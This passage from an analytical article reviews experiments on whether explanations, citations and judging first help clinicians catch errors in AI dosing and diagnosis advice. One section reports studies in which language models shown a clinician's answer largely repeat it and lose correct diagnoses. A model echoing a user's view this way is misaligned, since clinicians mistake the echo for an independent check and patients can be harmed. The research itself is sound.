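To test the explanations, He and colleagues recruited eight clinicians, half with one to three years' experience and half with four to six. Each set doses for the same 40 patient records three times, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart, and nobody told the clinicians that the cases were repeats. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

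The average dosing error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with plain advice and 0.89 with explained advice. Only the overall fall from 1.14 to 0.89 was significant. He and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations may be indispensable in some settings, because plain advice did little without them. But plain advice reduced the error by 0.13 units and adding an explanation reduced it by a further 0.12, so the explanation helped about as much as the plain advice did. An average reduction of 0.12 units is equivalent to reducing the error by one unit in about one in every eight doses.

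Even that small gain may not have come from the explanation. The clinicians always saw the explained advice last, on their third pass through the records, so practice could have produced some or all of the improvement. He and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order may have had a minor effect. Randomizing the order would have dealt with the problem.

Confidence rose more clearly, averaging 7.18 on a scale of 1 to 10 without AI, 7.79 with plain advice and 8.49 with explained advice. Both kinds of advice produced significant increases over working alone. When explanations were added, the more experienced group became significantly more confident, but their accuracy changed only modestly. Greater confidence is useful if it spares clinicians needless worry about a sound dose, but it could also keep them from asking a colleague about a bad one.

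The improvement in accuracy was significant only among the less experienced clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, similarly found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, though not consistently. With four people in each group, one unusually good or bad prescriber could account for much of the difference.

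He and colleagues also tried deliberately faulty explanations on ten cases. They shuffled the factors and their effects, so that an explanation might pair a patient's weight with the effect of his blood sugar. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that the clinicians did read the explanations, which gives some support to the theory behind them. But the researchers scored benefit by combining accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who noticed the fault and sensibly became less confident, but prescribed the same dose, could have counted as harmed.

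The insulin study therefore hints that richer explanations may help where the simple lists tested in 2021 and 2023 did not, but it is too small and too open to practice effects to overturn the earlier results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies from many fields and found that adding explanations to AI advice improves performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects.

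### Feeling helped and being helped

Hospitals often ask staff whether they find an explanation useful, because this is much cheaper than measuring their decisions. The antidepressant experiment shows that the answers can be misleading. When the advice was incorrect, clinicians rated the system's help at 3.48 out of 5 with a feature-based explanation and 3.38 with no explanation. The difference was not significant, yet clinicians were least accurate of all when incorrect advice came with a feature-based explanation. Their confidence also stayed about the same whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

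Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they were not familiar at all. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the system as more useful, and to be more confident and less accurate. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience of such systems affects how people use them. Another possibility is that some respondents, who had been recruited through social media and paid with a gift card, gave high ratings throughout without reading the cases closely.

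In the 2023 experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to judge an explanation. That seems right, but their comparison is weaker evidence for it than the accuracy scores from 2021. A doctor might rate an explanation highly because it convinced her to reject the recommended dose.

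People may also like an explanation because it agrees with them. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred Shapley bar charts to two other kinds of explanation, partly because the charts looked familiar and gave a quick overview. These qualities help in a busy clinic, but they don't help a clinician notice that kidney function has been left out.

### Could the experiments have found the benefit?

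An experiment can show whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes only if it includes wrong advice, scores it separately from right advice, and shows it both with and without an explanation. Festor and colleagues' simulated ward for 38 intensive care doctors also belongs in the comparison because it included deliberately unsafe doses.

| Experiment | Scored wrong advice separately | Compared explained and plain advice |
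|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Yes | Yes |
| Intensive care, written cases | No | Yes |
| Insulin | No | Yes |
| Intensive care, simulated ward | Yes | No |

Only the antidepressant experiment did both, and it was too small to test reliably whether explanations reduce the harm from incorrect advice. Jacobs and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on their scale. Incorrect advice without an explanation lowered scores by only about 0.06 points, so even an explanation that undid all of the harm could easily have failed to produce a significant result. The researchers also didn't vary whether an explanation exposed the error, which supporters think is what matters.

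In the simulated ward, doctors examined a mannequin, chose their own doses and then saw the AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They distinguished unsafe from safe recommendations much better than the Kenyan officers did with red alerts. But because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had already chosen their own, they may not have needed an explanation to recognize the unsafe ones.

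*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of these doctors looked. If doctors use explanations to "debug" advice, as has been theorised, they should look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe. The doctors looked more at the AI's screen as a whole when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. On the explanations themselves, they averaged 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors' ratings of each explanation also didn't match how much they looked at it.

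A better test would use doses that are plausible but wrong for a particular reason, such as the 9 units of insulin for a man whose kidneys are failing. Some clinicians would see only the dose, and others would also see a list of factors that didn't include his kidney function. The test would also need correct doses with equally short lists, because an explanation that made clinicians suspicious of everything would help them catch more mistakes but still do harm. For nurses, the test should include patients they can examine and question, since the fact missing from the list may not be in the record.

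## Explanations in diagnosis experiments

Three diagnosis experiments come closer than the prescribing ones to showing whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, because all three measured how clinicians did with wrong advice separately from how they did with right advice. Two of them also compared advice that came with an explanation to advice that didn't. The diagnosis experiments tested heat maps, similar images, written rationales and citations, while the prescribing experiments mainly tested lists of the factors behind a dose. Most of the clinicians were doctors, but one experiment included nurse practitioners.

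### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. For each patient, the clinicians read the history and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) or a combination.

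In some cases, the clinicians also saw a model's estimate for each diagnosis. The researchers used a standard model and several deliberately biased ones. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Another did the same with heart failure in people with obesity, and a third with COPD whenever the X-ray was blurred. Every clinician saw both standard and biased predictions, but only half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

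| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard model, no heat map | 76% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat map | 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 64% | −9.1 |

Heat maps added 1.5 points to the benefit of the standard model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less. They may therefore have prevented none of the harm or more than half of it, but they very probably did not prevent all of it.

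This is disappointing because explanations are supposed to reveal the kind of error the researchers built into the models. The biased models made systematic mistakes, and their heat maps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model but not what the model inferred from it. Suppose a model infers from a patient's thin bones that she is in her eighties, and predicts pneumonia because of her age. An accurate heat map would highlight her ribs and spine. To catch the mistake, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that bone can reveal age, and guess that the model is treating age as a sign of pneumonia. The clinician could just as easily conclude that the model had detected something in the lung behind the ribs. Blurring is even harder to spot with a heat map, because it affects the whole image rather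 than one area.

### Four displays for lay people

A heat map leaves the clinician to work out what the model saw, whereas a written rationale tells her. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph:

- the prediction alone, with the model's confidence
- the prediction and a heat map
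- the prediction and similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction and a rationale written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images

Their preprint appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

In the preprint, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs. Each person saw only one of the four displays. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

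| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. With the written rationale, the gain was about 1.6 times as large as with the prediction alone, and the loss was about 1.4 times as large. The rationale seems to have made people follow the AI more, without helping them tell when to follow it.

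The written rationale still performed better overall because the AI was wrong only one time in six. Based on the figures in the table, the rationale would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. These comparisons are uncertain because, after statistical adjustment, the extra harm from the written rationale was about 5 points and only just significant, and the overall differences between displays were not significant.

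The average improvement also came mostly from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half of the photographs showed moles, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point. The AI mostly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for melanomas, which is useful, but missing a melanoma is more dangerous.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. Written rationales could persuade people even when they were poor. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did about 12 points better with a written rationale than with a heat map, and 9 points better than with similar images.

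In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model's rationale for that diagnosis included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole was somewhat irregular, so a lay person who checked its shape would have seen the irregularity and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely described signs that weren't there, but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

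### The same displays for doctors

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care doctors, who had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. On average, the AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points to about 33%.

The improvement was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written rationale. The difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the rationale to 4 points better. Zewe reports in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That was true of the averages in this sample, but those averages are not good evidence that written rationales make doctors less accurate.

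When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points with any of the displays. If wrong advice made almost no difference, the overall improvement implies a gain of about 27 points when the AI was right.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's mistakes, but accuracy can't show how often the doctors followed wrong advice. Across all 153 doctors, there were about 380 cases with wrong advice. If the doctors would have been right about 11.5% of these on their own, the advice could have turned only about 44 right answers into wrong ones, or 11 for each display. Accuracy also wouldn't change when a doctor replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

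Under-reliance was probably a bigger problem. By the same rough estimate, the doctors' first choice was wrong in about six out of ten cases where the AI had shown them the right answer. Accuracy was much higher, at about 60% of all cases, when the right answer could be any of a doctor's three diagnoses. Many doctors apparently added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first. That may be sensible when they have only a photograph, because a real patient's history or a test could later show which diagnosis is right.

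The researchers also identified "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. They did worse on their own before seeing the AI, which suggests that those who most need help are the most easily misled. But the definition would produce some of this pattern by itself. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and could then be counted as deferential.

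Better evidence that knowledge protects people comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu's explanation, in Zewe's article, is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasoning against it, while a lay person uses that reasoning to form an opinion. If so, a nurse could be easier to mislead about a rash she has never seen than about a wound she dresses every day.

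The written rationales did seem to help in one way, by making doctors' confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written rationale and 0.08 without AI, and the rationale still helped when the AI was wrong. This could matter in practice because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test.

### Answers with citations

Chanda and colleagues tested citations instead of written rationales. The system searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then passes the ten most relevant passages to a language model, which answers a multiple-choice question and lists the passages it used. The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% on their own to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers and citations.

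Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The study had no group that reconsidered without AI or looked up the answer in a textbook, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but not as well as if they had always accepted its answer.

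The physicians' behaviour differed sharply depending on whether they thought the citations supported the AI's answer. For each cited passage, a physician was asked, "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" An answer counted as supported if that physician said yes to at least one passage, whether or not the text proved the answer.

| | Supported | Not supported |
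|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance: switched to the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Relative self-reliance: kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the AI was wrong, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases if the AI seemed to have support and in 2 of 25 if it seemed to have none.

The study can't establish that convincing citations caused physicians to follow wrong answers, because the researchers did not randomly assign citations. The system chose them, every answer came with some, and the physicians judged them after seeing the AI's answer. A physician who was already starting to accept that answer may have judged its citations more favorably. For example, a physician hesitating between rosacea and lupus might see that the AI has chosen lupus, and then find that a general passage about lupus seems to fit. In that case,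 her change of mind would explain her rating of the citation.

Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer, which may have reduced this problem. But physicians agreed only weakly to moderately about individual citations, so the ratings depended a good deal on which physician gave them. The results for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The researchers call these estimates imprecise and observational, although their abstract says perceived support "increased" the adoption of correct advice.

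A proposed experiment would show whether citations lead physicians to follow wrong answers. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only cover the same topic, or contradict them, and would show some answers without citations. If physicians followed wrong answers more often with a passage on the same topic than with no citation, the citation would be the cause.

### The average effect of explanations

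Haag's meta-analysis pooled results from 27 articles on people making classification decisions, in medicine and elsewhere. The main comparison, which covered 7,706 participants, was between AI advice with and without an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

Individual accuracy among Xu and colleagues' lay participants had a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be a small gain for them, just under 2 points. The three explanations in that experiment raised accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.9 points compared with showing the prediction alone. In the respiratory failure experiment, the heat maps added 1.5 points to the standard model's benefit.

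Haag also compared AI advice with explanations to no AI help at all and found a much larger effect of 0.52. This figure includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so a developer who quoted it as the benefit of explanations would overstate that benefit.

Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear randomisation or from dropping participants after the experiment began. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 (not significant) in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant. The high-risk group was small, and its studies may have differed in other ways, so weak methods may not account for the whole gap. The pattern also didn't appear in the comparison with no AI help.

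A more basic limitation is that Haag measured the share of all decisions that were right, without separating cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The small average benefit could therefore come from people following a usually right AI more often, as lay people did with the written rationales, rather than catching more of its mistakes.

Haag found no significant difference between three kinds of explanation: lists or maps of influential features, similar examples, and changes to the input that would have altered the output. So choosing a popular kind of explanation is unlikely to be enough. Haag suggests that what matters is how well the explanation fits the task, but didn't measure this in the meta-analysis.

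### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify whether the AI is right. If checking the answer with the explanation takes as much effort as solving the case from scratch, people will either solve it themselves, so the explanation adds nothing, or trust the AI without checking.

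Software that marks what it finds on an image can make its positive findings easier to check, but not its negative ones. For example, finding a hairline fracture on a wrist X-ray may take a minute of careful searching. If the software marks the fracture, a clinician can confirm it in seconds. But if it reports no fracture, it has nothing to mark, and she still has to search the whole image.

A quick check is useful only if wrong answers tend to fail it. The rationale about the irregular mole was easy to check, since anyone could see that the two halves didn't match. But many harmless moles are irregular too, so the check was little help in judging whether this one was melanoma. The argument is better stated with both conditions: the check has to take less work than solving the case, and right answers have to pass it much more often than wrong ones.

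Most of the results fit this version. A clinician who is shown a heat map on a chest X-ray still has to read the X-ray and weigh the history. Similar images are quick to compare, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment they always had the diagnosis the AI had predicted. A person who saw a harmless mole next to several melanomas would probably find some resemblance. Showing the closest melanomas alongside the closest harmless moles would have been a fairer check.

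Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, provide a cleaner example from outside medicine. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the AI more, but seeing them conflict made no difference. Agreement was very easy to see, but it was no guide to whether the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed.

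Citations met both conditions best. A physician can read a short passage faster than she can research a question, and the passages were informative. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting citation | 143 | 11 |
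| No supporting citation | 25 | 13 |

A physician who rejected every unsupported answer would have caught 13 of the AI's 24 wrong answers and rejected only 25 of its 168 right ones. In the formula for error after checking, d would be about 0.54 and f about 0.15. That is a fairly good check, but it leaves 11 wrong answers that look sound.

When physicians saw no support for the AI's answer and exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the AI's in 50 decisions and their own in 25. Always going back to their own answer would have lost twice as many right answers as it gained. A missing citation was therefore a good reason to look further, but not to reject the AI's answer in favor of their own first guess.

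*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference. The explanations resembled a dermatologist's reasoning, so these specialists may have found them easy to check. But the gain was modest, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The figures also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the dermatologists caught more mistakes.

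Two results are harder to explain with this argument. In the respiratory failure experiment, a clinician who saw a heat map highlight an irrelevant area could have ignored the model and relied on her own judgement, which would have restored her accuracy to about 73%. That takes much less work than uncovering the bias. In the Ohio State experiment, participants followed predictions that the highlighted data did not support. In both experiments, people could have made a fairly easy check, but they either didn't make it or didn't act on what they saw.

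An easy check may therefore be necessary but not enough. The physicians in the citation study had to rate every passage before they could give a final answer, and the researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. On a ward, a nurse can accept a recommendation without opening its source, and if the system is usually right, she will probably open fewer sources over time. A hospital can't assume that its citations will work as well as they did in the study unless its staff read them.

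Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would put less weight on this kind of checking. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they argue for moving from after-the-fact explanations to verification, in which experts systematically test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such testing could have exposed the biased pneumonia model quickly, because comparing results for patients over and under 80 would have revealed its errors. A clinician looking at one patient's heat map can't make that comparison. But testing shows only how often a system is wrong about a certain kind of patient, so a nurse still has to judge whether it is right about the patient in front of her.

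## Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital could have clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's answer, instead of giving them an explanation to look at afterwards. They would then have something to compare the answer with. The doctors in the simulated intensive care ward chose their own doses before seeing the AI's. This may be why they said they would stop most of the AI's unsafe doses, but the experiment didn't test what happens when doctors see the AI's dose first.

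### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

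In one group, 27 doctors pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. The AI could also compare its diagnoses with the doctor's in a table and criticise both.

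| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The scores are marks on a 19-point scheme, not the share of cases the doctors got right. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median rather than the mean.

Doctors did significantly better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its answer before or after judging the case themselves. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by about 9 points.

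The trial therefore doesn't support judging first, at least with an AI this good. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than doctors using conventional resources, so any arrangement that made them follow it more would probably have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's answer is more persuasive when doctors see it before finishing their own assessment. That would lower both f and d in the formula for error after checking, but a trial with a strong AI mostly measures the benefit of a lower f. The researchers didn't score wrong advice separately, so the trial can't show which order better protects patients from the AI's mistakes.

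The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% also comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second. Some of their 7-point improvement may come from looking at the case again. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* suggests that clinicians who form a view first keep their good answers but leave much of the AI's good advice unused. Its participants diagnosed difficult kidney cases, and their initially correct answers rarely became wrong after they saw the AI's suggestions. With the AI, they had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, which was higher than the 37.2% without it but lower than the 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

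### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

The doctors who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial didn't get a fully independent second opinion, because the AI could read their answers. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but its analysis still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases. In 29 matching cases where the AI answered first, its diagnoses included all three that a doctor had listed for the same case only 3% of the time.

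Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same effect when they ran GPT-4o on data from the trial. At least three of its diagnoses matched the clinician's in 8.3% of runs without the clinician's answers, compared with 79.4% of runs with them.

They also gave 21 versions of eight models the views of a simulated clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. Fourteen versions then included the right diagnosis significantly less often than they had without those views. The fall averaged 5.4 percentage points across all 21 versions, but was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may have less of this problem.

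A nurse who types "probably anxiety" and gets back "anxiety" may think the model reached the same conclusion independently, when it has repeated hers. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to save her answer, send the model only the findings, and then show her both answers. AI Consult doesn't work this way, which could be one reason its most serious failures in the 2024 records mostly involved endorsing an officer's mistake. A tool has to read a plan to criticise it, but it could first produce its own assessment from the findings.

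### Two separate answers and a tiebreaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further and propose that the first clinician should not see the AI's answer at all. They call their procedure a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

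For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person has to vote only when the first person and the AI disagree. Both people need to be good at judging the case, but neither has to decide whether to trust the AI.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using ten existing datasets in which some people had judged cases alone and others had judged them with AI advice. They calculated what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of people who had worked alone. Four datasets came from doctors diagnosing skin lesions or growths in the bowel. The others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

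The advantage came from how the two methods settled disagreements. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases. The first person and the AI disagreed in about 340 of them.

| Final decisions that were right | AI right, first person wrong (210 cases) | AI wrong, first person right (130 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Tiebreaker decides | 149 | 61 | 210 |

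People given AI advice mostly kept their own answers. They adopted the AI's right answer 34% of the time and kept their own right answer 80% of the time. These rates are close to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, although Berger and colleagues had to estimate them for datasets in which no single person judged the case both ways. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

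The tree is worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it makes fewer errors overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Based on the averages Berger and colleagues report, the tree would lose its advantage if an error did about three times as much harm in a case the AI got wrong as in a case it got right. That is quite possible for a tool whose typical mistake is to miss a patient who is getting worse.

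The tree also often uses two people, while the AI advice goes to one, so some of the improvement may come from having a second person. A fairer test would have let people with AI advice consult a colleague.

### Against advice with explanations

Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues report that the tree was more accurate in 11 of these comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. But the tree could be counted as more accurate if it was more likely than not to be at least one percentage point better.

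The 95% intervals exclude zero in only four of the 11. In three of those four, people judging hotel reviews saw an explanation but not the AI's answer, so they had no advice to follow. In the remaining 13 comparisons, people saw both the explanation and the answer. The tree was clearly better in one of these and clearly worse in two. In the other ten, the difference could be in either direction.

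The only clear improvement came in the comparison most relevant to medicine. It uses an earlier experiment by Chanda and colleagues, in which 116 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with explanations as well. In that experiment, explanations added nothing to plain advice, unlike in the study of 76 dermatologists described earlier. The tree was about 3 points more accurate than explained advice, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.7. The tree used the dermatologists' first-round answers, so any benefit from practice would have favoured explained advice.

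Both clear losses came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. Berger and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where one of them is wrong and the tiebreaker is right. For the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, the formula gives about 70%, far worse than the AI alone. For nurses who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, it gives 92.8%, better than either. The tree beats that AI only if the nurses are right more than 75% of the time.

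### Errors that overlap

The formula assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, and the benefit shrinks if they tend to get the same cases wrong. For example, if a nurse and an AI each judge whether ten patients need a doctor within the hour, and both are wrong about the same two, comparing their answers won't reveal either mistake.

| Nurse wrong about | AI wrong about | They disagree about | Errors they agree on |
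|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 3 and 7 | Patients 3 and 7 | Nobody | 2 |
| Patients 3 and 7 | Patients 7 and 9 | Patients 3 and 9 | 1 |
| Patients 3 and 7 | Patients 5 and 9 | Patients 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0 |

The nurse and the AI are each 80% accurate in every row. In the first row, the AI adds no protection, because it agrees with the nurse on every patient and so gives the nurse no reason to look again at patients 3 and 7. Their agreement may make the nurse more confident. In the last row, every mistake produces a disagreement, so a tiebreaker could correct all of them. But a tiebreaker who is right about only two of the four patients they disagree on leaves two errors, as many as the nurse would have made alone.

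In Berger and colleagues' data, tiebreakers were right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong, even in cases the first person got right. This suggests that some overlap between people's errors and the AI's is normal, since cases the AI gets wrong are apparently often hard for people too.

### An audit of shared errors

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without AI. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. Because this first audit can't show what clinicians will do with the model's advice, the hospital repeats it with clinicians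 using the model.

Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The example's rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times that. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, rejecting a model when this ratio is above 1.2.

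That rule could reject the better tool. Suppose a second model is wrong in only 20 cases, all of which clinicians also get wrong.

| Out of 1,000 cases | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 75 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Shared errors compared with chance | 2.1 times | 10.5 times |

The second model fails the rule by a wide margin, yet it is never wrong when the clinician is right. If tiebreakers were always right, the first model would leave 15 errors and the second 20. If they were right 80% of the time, the first would leave 43 and the second 35. The four counts are therefore more useful than the ratio, especially if the hospital also records how serious each error was. Amoei and colleagues do want a separate, stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

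The audit would also be expensive because it needs so many cases. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and model whose errors were truly independent would pass the 1.2 rule in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. A small hospital could hardly have experts review 20,000 cases, and the audit would have to be repeated, because Amoei and colleagues want a new one after every major change to the model.

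The evidence for the proposal is indirect, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these four counts for its own cases. They support the proposal with a study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other. They also cite research on mammograms in which lesions that were hard for radiologists were also hard for AI, which is a reason not to assume that the two make errors independently.

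### Using these methods on a ward

Judging first seems to add little time. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 688 seconds a case when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 631 when they saw it first, a difference that wasn't significant. The gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found no overall difference in time between working with and without a language model, but the estimate ranged from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

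Using a tiebreaker takes more work, and 20% to 49% of cases in Berger and colleagues' datasets needed one. In the table of 1,000 cases, 340 extra judgements produced 35 more right decisions, or about one for every ten judgements. This could be worthwhile for reading scans, where a second specialist can look at the image later. At night on a surgical ward, the second nurse may be busy with her own patients, and a patient with sepsis can't wait long for her.

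The tiebreaker also has to know what the first nurse knows. In the datasets, everyone judged the same image or text. On the ward, only the patient's own nurse may know that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom. A colleague who looks only at the chart may agree with the sepsis program because neither has that information. The colleague would have to see the patient or hear the nurse's observations before judging the case.

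Some tools make it hard for the nurse to judge first. A sepsis alert reveals the program's answer as soon as it appears, so she would have to record her own view of every patient beforehand. That is practical at triage or during scheduled observations, when she assesses each patient anyway. When the AI drafts a care plan or message, judging the case fully first would mean writing the text herself, which defeats the purpose of the draft. Before opening the draft, she could instead note the two or three points it must contain.

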